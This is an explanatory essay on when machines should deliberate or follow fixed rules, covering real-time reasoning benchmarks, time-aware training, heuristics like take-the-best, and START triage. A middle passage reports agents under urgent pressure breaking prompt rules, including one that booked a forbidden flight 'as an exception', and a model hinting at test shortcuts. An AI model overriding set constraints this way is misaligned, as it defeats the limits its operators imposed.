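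The main experiments used two DeepSeek models. The *reactive agent* ran V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose a move at every step. The *planning agent* ran R1, which reasons at length, and took as many steps as it needed before carrying out a sequence of moves. The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also includes AgileThinker, which combines the two agents.

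| Tokens per step | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent was by far the better of the two single agents when it had plenty of time, but it was almost useless when it had little. It often made good plans for a position that had since changed. In one game of Snake, it worked out a sensible route while the snake kept moving, then followed the route into a wall. Planning and reacting break even somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens per step.

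The reactive agent always finished within the step, so time pressure didn't affect it, but difficulty did. At 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on the easy versions of the games to 0.15 on the hard ones, which have more obstacles or need longer routes. AgileThinker, which adds planning to quick reactions, scored 0.88 on the easy versions and 0.50 on the hard ones, so planning didn't help on the easy versions.

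AgileThinker runs two models at the same time. One plans continuously, starting from a snapshot of the game that may be several steps old. The other, a reactive model, chooses a move near the end of each step, using the current position and whatever the planner has written so far. The reactive model needs enough time to make use of the plan. With 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker scored best when the reactive model had about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and about 2,000 in the other two games. Scores were low when the reactive model had only 500.

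Unfinished reasoning helped a second model but was not useful on its own. When the experimenters cut R1 off at 4,000 tokens and asked for a move at every step, it scored 0.01. It usually had not produced a move by the cutoff, so the default action was used instead. R1 is therefore not an anytime algorithm, which would have a usable answer ready whenever it was stopped, though AgileThinker comes closer to being one.

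When the experimenters ran the games in real time, a step of 8,000 tokens lasted about six minutes. AgileThinker still beat both single agents in all three games, scoring 0.88 in Freeway against 0.24 for the reactive agent and 0.12 for the planner. But six minutes per action is far too slow for a task like driving. The experiment shows that the value of planning changes with the time available, but finding the actual point at which planning becomes worthwhile would require a faster system.

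### How little this evidence covers fixed rules

Both benchmarks mostly compare short reasoning with long reasoning. The low-effort models and the reactive agent still weigh the particular case, so a poor result for high effort isn't evidence for using a fixed rule. The tasks also involve games and web pages, where a mistake loses points but doesn't hurt anyone. As the break-even calculation showed, a much longer delay can be justified when mistakes are more serious.

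In these tests, a version of the planning agent in Real-Time Reasoning Gym came closest to following a fixed rule. R1 wrote a short program, which then chose the moves without further reasoning. In Freeway, the program scored 0.96 at 16,000 tokens per step, slightly ahead of AgileThinker. At 4,000 tokens it scored 0.35, better than the reactive agent's 0.29 and the ordinary planner's 0.12. In Snake it never scored more than 0.23.

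A simple search through the possible moves solves Freeway, so a program can choose every move. Snake has no such shortcut, and R1's programs looked only a few moves ahead. Overcooked was difficult because the programs considered only part of the situation. One left the player standing idle with an onion when every pot was full, although soup was ready to serve.

The comparison puts preset procedures at a disadvantage in one respect, because R1 wrote its programs during the game, whereas a designer would write them beforehand. Writing under time pressure is probably why the programs did worse at tighter limits, even in Freeway. But a program that searches through possible routes is much more sophisticated than a simple rule like "brake", and is closer to the precomputed table in ACAS X.

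### Making time part of the training

Some of the overthinking probably comes from training. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, trained a simple program to choose among five modes of deliberation before acting on a task with a deadline. The slower modes were more accurate. The program, which was not a language model, learned by trial and error which mode to use for each combination of urgency and difficulty. They trained one copy in a world where thinking took no time and another where it did.

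When the copy trained with no penalty for thinking faced real deadlines, it chose the slowest mode in 94% of tasks, ran out of time in 79% and succeeded in 16%. The other copy chose the slowest mode in 21% of tasks, never ran out of time and succeeded in 47%. The gap in timeouts was larger when tasks came in a sequence, because time wasted on early tasks left too little for later ones. In sequences, the first copy ran out of time in 89% of tasks and the other in 4%.

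This outcome largely followed from the simulation's design, which assumed that slow thinking was more accurate and gave the first copy no incentive to learn anything else. It is still a useful warning, because developers often train language models in much the same way, rewarding correct answers without penalizing slow ones.

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, on difficult mathematics problems, each with a budget of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a version rewarded for any correct answer solved 79% of the problems, but only 28% within the budget. A version rewarded only for correct answers within the budget solved 73% within it. The second version's overall accuracy was about two points lower, but it used an average of 421 tokens instead of 1,892, so most of the first version's reasoning was apparently unnecessary.

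Models do worse under time limits when the problems are harder. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a timer and three quarters of the time they normally took. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 each finished a third of the problems on time. Qwen3-8B finished 30%, and a version trained to use the timer finished 53%. But the training raised correct answers only from 27% to 33%, so many of the additional on-time answers were wrong.

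The best model size also depended on how long each move took to carry out. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3 models of different sizes play text adventure games under time limits. In one game with no delay between moves, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter one at limits of 50 to 120 seconds because it had time for more moves. When every move took about 50 seconds to carry out, all the models made a similar number of moves, and the largest did best.

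Long reasoning has another drawback if the model can't take in new information while it writes. In a simulated office, Li and colleagues had an assistant write a long document while emails with deadlines arrived. The assistant missed 53% of the deadlines when it checked its inbox only after finishing each part of the document, 44% when it checked at fixed intervals, and 31% when new emails could interrupt its writing. It still completed nearly all of the main task. In a changing environment, being able to interrupt a model's reasoning may matter as much as shortening it.

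### Urgent wording is different from elapsed time

Some experiments run a real clock, while others only tell the model that time is short. Results from one kind don't apply to the other. A model can write less because a prompt sounds urgent and still miss the deadline, or it can miss a real deadline because the prompt doesn't mention time.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) describes negotiations in which two copies of a model had 4 to 6 minutes to agree on a job offer. When GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was told the time limit only at the start, its copies reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. When they were also told at each turn how many seconds were left, they reached a deal in 32%. A reminder to "act with urgency", with no number, worked better still. The same model reached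 a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was a number of turns, so it was clearly able to negotiate.

Qwen3-8B closed 31% of deals with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, it closed none, because it wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message and had time for very few messages. Telling models to keep track of the time themselves raised the share of deals GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed from 2% to 36% in a later batch of runs, but did nothing for the smaller GPT-5-mini. A designer would do better to supply the remaining time from a clock than to rely on the model's own estimate.

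Urgent wording alone shortens a model's answers only slightly. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), answers were on average 11%, 8% and 6% shorter on three sets of questions, with the smallest reduction on the hardest set. In *MortalMATH* (2026), users asked for help with a mathematics problem while mentioning an emergency, such as a parachute that had failed to open, and reasoning models often still took 10 to 15 seconds to answer.

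More worryingly, urgency may make a model drop its safety constraints. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents rules that got in the way of their tasks. In one scenario, a user urgently had to reach Tokyo by 9:00, but the rules forbade air travel and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The agent tried the trains, found none that would arrive in time, and booked a flight "as an exception". Under high pressure, the share of constraints satisfied fell from 71% to 55% for GPT-4o and from 69% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

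Those models are now old. The high-pressure scenarios also combined urgent wording with blocked or impossible goals, so we can't tell from the totals how much of the fall came from urgency. Jiang and Tang report that an agent at the same dead end declined to continue without the urgent wording. This is some evidence that the wording matters, but it comes from a case study.

Two other experiments tested wording more directly, but neither is conclusive. In *Under Pressure* (2026), a very small model used language that suggested a shortcut in 3 of 20 runs with an urgent prompt and in none of 20 with a calm one. That difference could easily be chance. The model also passed all the hidden tests in 8 of the urgent runs and only 1 of the calm ones.

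*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) asked seven models to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. By a standard measure, adding pressure to the wording made the models 2.8 times as impatient in a fresh conversation and 12.6 times as impatient when they had already answered the same questions without it. The proposed explanation is that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. Experimenters who add urgency partway through a conversation may therefore overestimate its effect.

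The no-flights rule in Jiang and Tang's scenario was only text in a prompt. The agent used contextual judgment, weighing the rule against the user's goal and setting it aside. Repeating the rules prominently didn't help GPT-4o, which satisfied 51% of constraints under pressure with the reminders and 55% without them. Asking it to criticize its own plan before acting didn't help either. To make the rule fixed, a designer would have to enforce it in the software around the model, for example by removing the agent's ability to book flights.

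## When a few cues predict as well as a fuller model

The break-even formula assumes that deliberation is right more often than the fixed rule. If both are right equally often, no delay is worthwhile. A designer should therefore find out how much accuracy deliberation adds before working out how long a machine can spend on it.

Using more information usually makes a method more accurate on the cases it has already learned from, but on new cases it often helps little and can make the answers worse.

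Sometimes a single cue carries nearly all the relevant information. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) gives the example of the airliner that lost both engines after hitting a flock of geese over New York City on January 15, 2009. Whether it could glide back to LaGuardia Airport depended on its weight, speed and height, and on the wind. Pilots check whether their intended landing spot stays still in the windshield, rather than calculating with these variables. If the spot drifts upward, the plane will come down short of it. The crew saw that LaGuardia was out of reach and landed on the Hudson River.

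Most cues are much less informative than that, so a rule usually needs some way of handling several.

### Two simple rules, worked through

Most of the research concerns *paired comparisons*, where the task is to judge which of two options ranks higher on something that can't be observed directly, such as the price two houses will sell for. The simplest versions use only yes-or-no cues.

*Take-the-best* is a form of the lexicographic rule that did well under time pressure in Payne, Bettman and Johnson's simulation. It works as follows:

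1. Rank the cues by validity. A cue's *validity* is the share of correct answers it gives, counting only the pairs in which the two options differ on that cue.
2. Compare the two options on the highest-ranked cue.
3. If they differ, choose the option that the cue favors and ignore all the other cues.
4. If they don't differ, go on to the next cue. If no cues are left, guess.

*Tallying* counts the cues in favor of each option and picks the option with more. It doesn't require ranking the cues, but the designer has to know whether each cue counts for or against an option.

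The table below, from *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008), covers four of the 50 US cities in a 1980s data set on homelessness. A 1 means that the cue points to more homelessness. The cues are in order of validity, starting with rent control at 0.90.

| Cue | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
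| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Total* | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| *Homeless people per million* | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

Four cities make six pairs. Take-the-best decides four of them on rent control alone. It needs the second cue to rank Chicago and New Orleans, and all six cues to rank Los Angeles and New York, because those two cities differ only on public housing. It gets five pairs right but wrongly ranks New York above Chicago, because New York has rent control and Chicago doesn't.

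Tallying compares the totals. It also ranks New York above Chicago, so it gets the same five pairs right, but it looks up six cues every time, while take-the-best looks up two on average. The two rules can rank cities differently. If a fifth city had rent control, high unemployment and high poverty, but a 0 on every other cue, take-the-best would rank it above Chicago and tallying would rank it below.

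Suppose a designer had to rank the cues using data on only these four cities. Among the pairs where the cities differ on a given cue, rent control is right in three of four, for a validity of 0.75, public housing in all four, and vacant homes in all three. With public housing and vacant homes ranked at the top, take-the-best gets all six pairs right. But over the full data set, public housing is the weakest of the six cues. The designer would also conclude that a warm climate predicts less homelessness, because that cue is wrong in two of its three pairs.

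The new ranking is perfect for the four cities it came from and would probably do worse on the other 46. This is *overfitting*, where a method picks up chance details in its training data along with the real pattern.

### Bias, variance and noise

The usual explanation of why a simple method can win divides its expected squared error into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

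*Bias* is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction over all the training samples it might have received. *Variance* measures how much the method's predictions change from one training sample to another. *Noise* is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

For example, a dispatcher has to predict how long ambulances will take to reach a hospital from two districts. The true averages are 19 and 21 minutes, and individual trips vary around them with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, so the noise is 4², or 16. A simple rule predicts the average of all past trips for both districts. It is wrong by 1 minute on average in each district, so its squared bias is 1. A more flexible model uses a separate average for each district. It has no bias, but each average is based on only half as many trips, so its variance is twice as large.

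| Past trips per district | Simple rule: bias² + variance + noise | Separate averages: bias² + variance + noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 | 0 + 8 + 16 = 24 |
| 8 | 1 + 1 + 16 = 18 | 0 + 2 + 16 = 18 |
| 50 | 1 + 0.16 + 16 = 17.16 | 0 + 0.32 + 16 = 16.32 |

With two trips per district, the simple rule predicts better, even though the districts differ. The two methods predict equally well at eight trips, and after that the separate averages are better. More noise raises this threshold. If trip times varied by 8 minutes instead of 4, the separate averages would need 32 trips per district to predict as well as the simple rule.

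Only one cue is in dispute here, whereas a model that estimates weights for ten cues, and perhaps their interactions, can go wrong in far more ways on a small sample.

In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with real weather. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More complex curves matched the sampled days better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. They then invented a location where the true temperature curve was of degree 3. A degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true pattern.

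Take-the-best keeps variance low by judging each cue separately. A more careful version, greedy take-the-best, chooses each cue after the first by how well it does on the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. This accounts for overlap between cues and fits known data better, but each successive cue is ranked using fewer pairs. Şimşek and Buckmann compared the two methods on 63 data sets. In 35 of them, take-the-best was more accurate on new cases at some training sizes and never less accurate. The greedy version had that advantage in only 4, and most of the remaining data sets showed no difference.

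### How simple rules did in competitions

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran the best-known competition. They used 20 data sets, each with 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The tasks included predicting which of two houses cost more, which of two professors earned more and which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from half the objects, then compared pairs from the other half.

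The main competitor was multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weight for each cue. It fitted the training data best. On new pairs, take-the-best was right about 71% of the time, tallying about 69% and regression about 68%. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, and the other two looked up 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences to predict the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

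Regression may have been a weak comparison, so Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey tried a Bayesian network on the same 20 problems. The network estimates how the cues depend on each other, and it took days of computing time. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues report that it predicted better on average, but that take-the-best came within three percentage points of it.

Other researchers compared take-the-best with machine-learning methods on the task of judging which of two German cities has more people. Nick Chater and colleagues found that take-the-best matched or beat a neural network and three other methods when it learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when it learned from more. But they tested each method on all the cities, including those it had learned from, which rewards overfitting. In a similar comparison, Brighton tested the methods only on new cities, and take-the-best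 outperformed the competing methods at every sample size.

Brighton and Gigerenzer, in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (2012), report similar results for house prices, mammal lifespans and the biodiversity of the Galápagos Islands. They compared take-the-best with a greedy version of it, two programs that build decision trees, and a method that copies the answer from the most similar known case. Take-the-best predicted best at most sample sizes, and at every sample size in some data sets.

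Simple rules have also done well in business. Managers at some companies treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase, and this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a sophisticated statistical model. An investment study compared dividing money equally among the available funds with 14 methods that calculated the best mix from ten years of stock data. Equal division ranked first of the 15 methods on one measure of returns and fifth on another.

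Gigerenzer and Brighton chose those examples to support their case, so the examples don't show how often a simple rule predicts better. Şimşek and Buckmann's 63 data sets are a better guide, although both researchers worked at the same institute as Gigerenzer. The table gives each method's average accuracy on new pairs after it learned from half the objects in a data set. Logistic regression is regression for yes-or-no outcomes, and CART is one of the tree-building programs.

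| Method | Correct on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| CART | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Single best cue, ignoring the rest | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

Here the fuller models were slightly more accurate than take-the-best, and tallying came last. This differs from the 1999 result, perhaps because Şimşek and Buckmann used the original numerical cues instead of converting them to yes-or-no values. The differences between methods are small in both studies. A designer with a moderate amount of data can expect take-the-best to be about as accurate as a fuller model on average, but not more accurate.

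With very few training cases, the order changed, and tallying generally did best. It has little to learn besides the direction of each cue, which it can learn quickly. If a cue is right 80% of the time, a single training comparison shows its true direction with a probability of 0.8. A rule that then uses the cue in the learned direction will be right in 68% of new cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). After three comparisons the figure is 74%, and after five it is 77%, close to the maximum of 80%.

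These competitions count every wrong answer equally, and most of their tasks don't involve emergencies. They show that a rule can ignore cues without losing much accuracy. Whether a particular system would lose much depends on that system's data.

### Checking whether a data set favors a simple rule

Researchers have identified several conditions under which a simple rule must give the same answers as a *linear model*, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. A designer can check a data set for all of them. Şimşek checked 51 data sets, from fields including medicine, engineering and transportation, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (2013).

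*Dominance* means that one option is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on at least one. Any sensible rule picks the dominant option. The designer can check for dominance by comparing the options cue by cue, and only needs to know which direction is better on each cue. In the table of cities, Los Angeles dominates the other three, and New York dominates New Orleans.

*Cumulative dominance* is a weaker condition, so it is more common. The designer lists the cues from the largest weight to the smallest and keeps a running total for each option. One option dominates another if its total is never lower and is higher at least once. The running totals are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 for New York, and 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for Chicago. Any linear model with positive weights in that order must rank New York above Chicago, and so makes the same mistake as the two simple rules. Adjusting the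 weights can't fix this unless the order of the cues also changes.

The weights are *noncompensatory* if each one is larger than the sum of all the later ones. The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 qualify, since 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, and so on down the list. The weights 5, 4 and 3 don't, because 4 + 3 is more than 5. With noncompensatory weights and yes-or-no cues, take-the-best always makes the same choice as the linear model if it checks the cues from largest weight to smallest. To test whether the weights are noncompensatory, the designer can fit a linear model, drop the plus and minus signs from its weights, sort them from largest to smallest, and compare each with the sum of those after it.

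On average, only 17% of the linear models Şimşek fitted to yes-or-no cues had noncompensatory weights. But the first cue on which two options differed still usually favored the same option as the full weighted sum. The table shows the share of pairs that met each condition in the median data set.

| Condition | Numerical cues | Yes-or-no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 16% | 54% |
| Cumulative dominance | 62% | 89% |
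| First differing cue agrees with the full weighted sum | 85% | 96% |

The last row is probably the most useful for a designer, because it measures agreement directly. If the simple rule and the linear model choose differently in 4% of cases, the linear model can be at most 4 percentage points more accurate. Designers still need to examine those cases separately, because they might include the serious accidents.

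A simple rule and a fuller model can agree and both be wrong. The accuracy of Şimşek's linear models ranged from 56% to 98% with numerical cues, so a simple rule that always agreed with the worst of them would be hardly better than a coin toss. Converting the numbers to yes or no lowered the linear models' average accuracy from 79% to 74%.

These conditions also don't guarantee that take-the-best will learn well from a sample, because they concern bias, not variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton simulated a world with unrelated cues and noncompensatory weights, where take-the-best has no bias, and the greedy version still predicted better. Take-the-best predicted better in another simulated world, where the cues overlapped heavily. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, conclude that take-the-best generally does better relative to other models the more the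 cues overlap. A designer can measure this overlap as the average correlation between cues.

The amount of data below which a simple rule predicts better depends on the competing model. Designers can check this by plotting a *learning curve* for each method. They set some cases aside for testing, train both methods on 10 of the remaining cases, then on 20, 40 and so on, and repeat this with different random selections. If the fuller model is still behind when it has all the available data, the simple rule is the better choice for now, though collecting more data may reverse the result if the fuller model's curve is still rising steeply.

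According to rules of thumb that Gigerenzer and Brighton take from work in the 1970s, tallying tends to beat regression when there are no more than ten cases per cue, the cues are correlated, and a linear model explains no more than half of the variation in the outcome.

The number of cues also affects the choice between the two simple rules. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues call information scarce when the number of cues is no more than log₂ of the number of objects. For 50 cities that limit is about 5.6, so the six cues in the table are slightly too many to count as scarce. In most small data sets with scarce information, take-the-best is more accurate than tallying. Tallying gains more from extra cues because errors from individual cues can cancel out.

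### The objection that weak cues should still count a little

In the ambulance example, the dispatcher either used the district fully or ignored it. The dispatcher could also start from the overall average and move part of the way toward the district's own average. With eight trips per district, moving halfway gives an expected error of 17.5, while both original methods give 18. With two trips, moving a fifth of the way gives 20.8, slightly better than the simple rule's 21. With 50 trips, the best choice is to move about 86% of the way. At every sample size, moving some of the way toward the district's average is better than ignoring the district.

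In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love make this objection to take-the-best and tallying in general. A *prior* is an assumption built into a model before training, and a stronger one takes more data to overcome. They prove that both rules are limiting cases of a fuller model, reached as its prior becomes infinitely strong.

For tallying, the proof starts with a regression in which the designer fixes the direction of each cue and a penalty pulls all the weights toward zero. With no penalty, this is ordinary regression with fixed directions. As the penalty grows, the weights shrink and become more equal. Only their relative sizes affect the choice between two options, so in the limit the model counts cues. For take-the-best, Parpart and colleagues use a different model, whose prior suppresses information about how the cues overlap.

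They then tried the whole range of strengths on Czerlinski's 20 data sets, and an intermediate strength gave both models their best accuracy on every one. They conclude that simple rules do well because their built-in assumptions are roughly right for many real problems, and that ignoring information is not itself an advantage.

In their simulations with fixed directions, even regression without a penalty did better than tallying. They say earlier results differed because regression had to learn the directions and sometimes got them wrong. This matters for engineers, who often know the directions beforehand, such as that a closer obstacle is more dangerous.

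Parpart and colleagues also show that the more accurate method can depend on the amount of training. In predicting which of two houses sold for more, take-the-best was more accurate than regression after 20 training comparisons and less accurate after 100. The second result probably overstates how well regression would judge unfamiliar houses, because all the comparisons came from the same 22 houses, and each house appeared about nine times in the 100 training comparisons.

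The heuristics side has given two replies, neither very detailed. Wang and colleagues argue that showing a rule to be a special case of a broader model is progress only if the broader model is equally specific. They point out that almost any formula is a special case of something. Einstein's E = mc², for example, is a second-degree polynomial. They were criticizing an earlier attempt to unify take-the-best with linear models, and their argument is weaker against Parpart and colleagues, whose models are fully specified and make testable predictions.

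Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, respond in passing to Parpart and colleagues. They object that the analysis covers a few basic heuristics in simple problems and assumes extensive knowledge of the possible states and outcomes. They argue that in an open world, a designer may not know all the possibilities, and estimated probabilities may stop being meaningful. That is a fair limit on the proof. But advocates of simple rules had used Czerlinski's data sets to make their own case, so they cannot easily dismiss the results as unrealistic.

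Choosing the strength of the prior is a more practical difficulty. Parpart and colleagues found the best strengths by measuring accuracy on the test cases, which a designer won't have. In the ambulance example, the right adjustment depends on the true difference between the districts, which nobody knows at the start. A dispatcher with two trips per district who moved 86% of the way would have an expected error of about 23, which is worse than ignoring the district. The most the dispatcher could have gained at that sample size was 0.2.

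The linear models in Şimşek's study used a penalty of this kind, and the software chose its strength by testing on parts of the training data. The penalty raised accuracy over ordinary regression by about 1% on average with numerical cues and by half that with yes-or-no cues. A lexicographic rule with the same cue order was on average 93.5% as accurate as the penalized model with numerical cues and 97.6% as accurate with yes-or-no cues. So the penalized model usually predicts best, by a noticeable amount with numerical cues and by little with yes-or-no cues.

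For a machine, Parpart and colleagues have the stronger argument in most cases. Training happens beforehand, and a computer can add up ten weighted cues in far less than a millisecond, so ignoring some cues saves almost no time if the designer already has them and a reasonable amount of data. Take-the-best saves time when each cue is slow to obtain, as when a paramedic has to count breaths or a car has to wait for another sensor reading. Tallying makes most sense when the designer has hardly any data for setting the weights. Both rules are also easier than a weighted sum for a person to apply or to check afterward.

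### Simple rules in machines

In a well-known 2023 study, Dauner and colleagues compared *planners*, the part of a driverless car's software that chooses its path and speed. They used closed-loop simulation, in which the planner's choices determine where the car goes next. A planner built on hand-written rules beat the learned planners of the time. The learned planners were better at predicting the path a human driver had taken in recorded traffic, but this didn't make them better at driving in the simulation.

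The winning planner was much more elaborate than take-the-best. It followed the center of the lane, simulated a small set of possible paths and speeds, scored each one and chose the best. Learned planners have also developed quickly in the three years since that result, so it doesn't show which kind is better today. It is still a good reason to include a rule-based planner in any comparison.

Fu and Sridharan's household assistant uses simple heuristics more directly. When someone asks it for "the drink" in a kitchen with several, the assistant first rules out objects it can't fetch. It then scores the rest on how well they match the words, whether they came up recently and whether this person usually wants them. In a simulated home, it consistently did better than the data-driven alternatives, including methods that used GPT-5.1, which is about a year old.

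The assistant tallies its cues, weighting each by how important it has proved to be. This puts it in the middle range that Parpart and colleagues recommend, rather than at the extreme where all cues count equally. If the best candidate isn't far enough ahead of the others, the assistant falls back on asking the person which object they meant, which takes time that a braking car doesn't have.

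## Building a rule and choosing which errors it makes

Take-the-best and tallying compare two options, but an emergency rule more often has to classify a single case, for example by deciding whether one casualty can wait. A *fast-and-frugal tree* does this by asking one question at a time. Keller and Katsikopoulos, in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, define it as a tree in which every question has at least one answer that ends the process with a decision. The designer has to name the harm the tree should prevent, choose and order the cues, decide which answers end the process, and set a cut-off for any numerical cue.

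### The harm and the cues

Naming the harm can be hard. Researchers still disagree, for example, about which disaster casualties should count as top priority. *Determining the optimal method of triage for the UK major incident setting* (Malik, 2024) recommends giving top priority to patients who need at least one of eight time-critical, life-saving interventions. This definition identifies the people for whom delay matters, which a general measure of injury severity may not do. The paper also reports that most existing triage tools came from expert opinion and went into use without formal validation, so a designer who copies one may be relying on untested opinion.

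Whoever is at the scene has to be able to read the cues in the time available. Hospital staff can look for internal bleeding with an ultrasound or CT scan. A responder among dozens of casualties can't, but can feel for a pulse at the wrist, which tends to disappear when blood pressure falls very low. The pulse is a worse cue than the scan, but checking it takes only a few seconds and needs no equipment.

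### START, step by step

Bhalla, Frey and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment and Sort, Assess, Lifesaving, Interventions, Treatment*, call START the standard triage algorithm since its development in the 1980s. A responder applies it in this order:

1. *Walking.* Anyone who can walk is *minor*.
2. *Breathing.* If a casualty isn't breathing, the responder repositions the head to open the airway. A casualty who then starts breathing is *immediate*, and one who doesn't is *deceased*.
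3. *Breathing rate.* Anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute is immediate.
4. *Circulation.* A casualty is immediate if there is no pulse at the wrist, or if color takes more than 2 seconds to return to a fingernail after the responder presses it. The responder also controls any bleeding.
5. *Commands.* A casualty who can't follow a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand", is immediate. One who can is *delayed*.

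Here is how START would sort three invented casualties:

| Casualty | What the responder finds | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Man with a broken wrist | Walks | Minor |
| Unconscious woman | Not breathing, but starts when the responder opens her airway | Immediate |
| Man with a stab wound in the abdomen | Can't stand, takes 24 breaths a minute, has a wrist pulse, squeezes the responder's hand when asked | Delayed |

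The stabbed man may be bleeding internally. START has no question about the type of injury, so he stays in the delayed group unless somebody rechecks him after he gets worse.

START fits the definition of a fast-and-frugal tree if the breathing check counts as one question with three answers: breathing unaided, breathing only after the responder opens the airway, and not breathing. Either of the last two answers ends the process. START also has four categories, whereas most research on rules of this kind deals with two.

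The walking question comes first because it sorts the most people. A responder can ask everyone who can walk to move to one side, then examine those who are left. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, compiled figures from ten bombings or groups of bombings, in which only 294 of 1,880 survivors (16%) had critical injuries.

The order of the last three questions affects only how long START takes. Fast breathing, poor circulation and failure to follow commands all lead to the immediate group, so a casualty with any of these signs ends up there whichever the responder checks first. Moving the walking question would change the results, because casualties who can walk are classed as minor. A woman who can walk but takes 34 breaths a minute is minor under START but would be immediate if the responder counted her breaths first.

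### How likely the danger must be

A designer who wants to choose between errors has to say how bad each one is. Let F be the cost of a needless action, M the cost of a missed danger and p the probability that the danger is real. Both costs are measured against what the right choice would have cost. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only when there is no danger. Not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better when

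p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1 / (1 + 20), or about 4.8%. At that probability, the system would raise 20 false alarms for each real danger, and their combined harm would equal the harm of the one miss it avoided. The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and about 1% if a miss is 100 times as bad.

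The same formula gives the 11% figure in the earlier example of a box on the highway. Pulling onto the shoulder for an empty box is 6 points worse than staying in lane, and if the box is a solid crate, staying in lane is 50 points worse than pulling over. The threshold is 6 / (6 + 50), or 10.7%.

The designer of a tree can apply the threshold to each group of cases the tree produces, even though the tree doesn't calculate a probability for each case. Suppose 3% of the casualties whom START classes as delayed turn out to need immediate treatment. With a threshold of 4.8%, that group should wait. If 8% of them needed immediate treatment, the designer should either have the whole group treated immediately or add a question to divide it.

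### Which answers end the process

A designer can change a tree's balance of errors without changing its questions or their order. In an example with invented figures, 20 of 100 casualties who can't walk but are breathing need immediate treatment. Each of START's last three signs is present in 60% of the urgent casualties and 10% of the others, and the signs occur independently.

In START, any one of the signs ends the process with "immediate". A designer could instead let a normal result end it with "delayed". For example, fast breathing could still mean immediate, but a casualty with normal breathing and good circulation would be delayed without a check on commands. With three yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, there are four such trees:

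| Signs needed for "immediate" | Sensitivity | Specificity | Urgent cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three (START) | 94% | 73% | 1.3 | 21.7 |
| Fast breathing, or both of the others | 74% | 89% | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| Fast breathing and at least one of the others | 50% | 98% | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| All three | 22% | 99.9% | 15.7 | 0.1 |

START's version does the least total harm here whenever a miss is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the third tree is best. *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer, 2011) connects trees like these with signal detection theory, which deals with how readily a decision-maker should report a danger when the evidence is uncertain.

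The best tree also depends on how common the danger is. If only 2 of the 100 casualties were urgent, the second tree would be better than START's even if a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm, because there would be many more non-urgent casualties to flag by mistake. The table also makes START look better than it is on real injuries. Real signs often occur together or not at all, and START's measured sensitivity is much lower than 94%.

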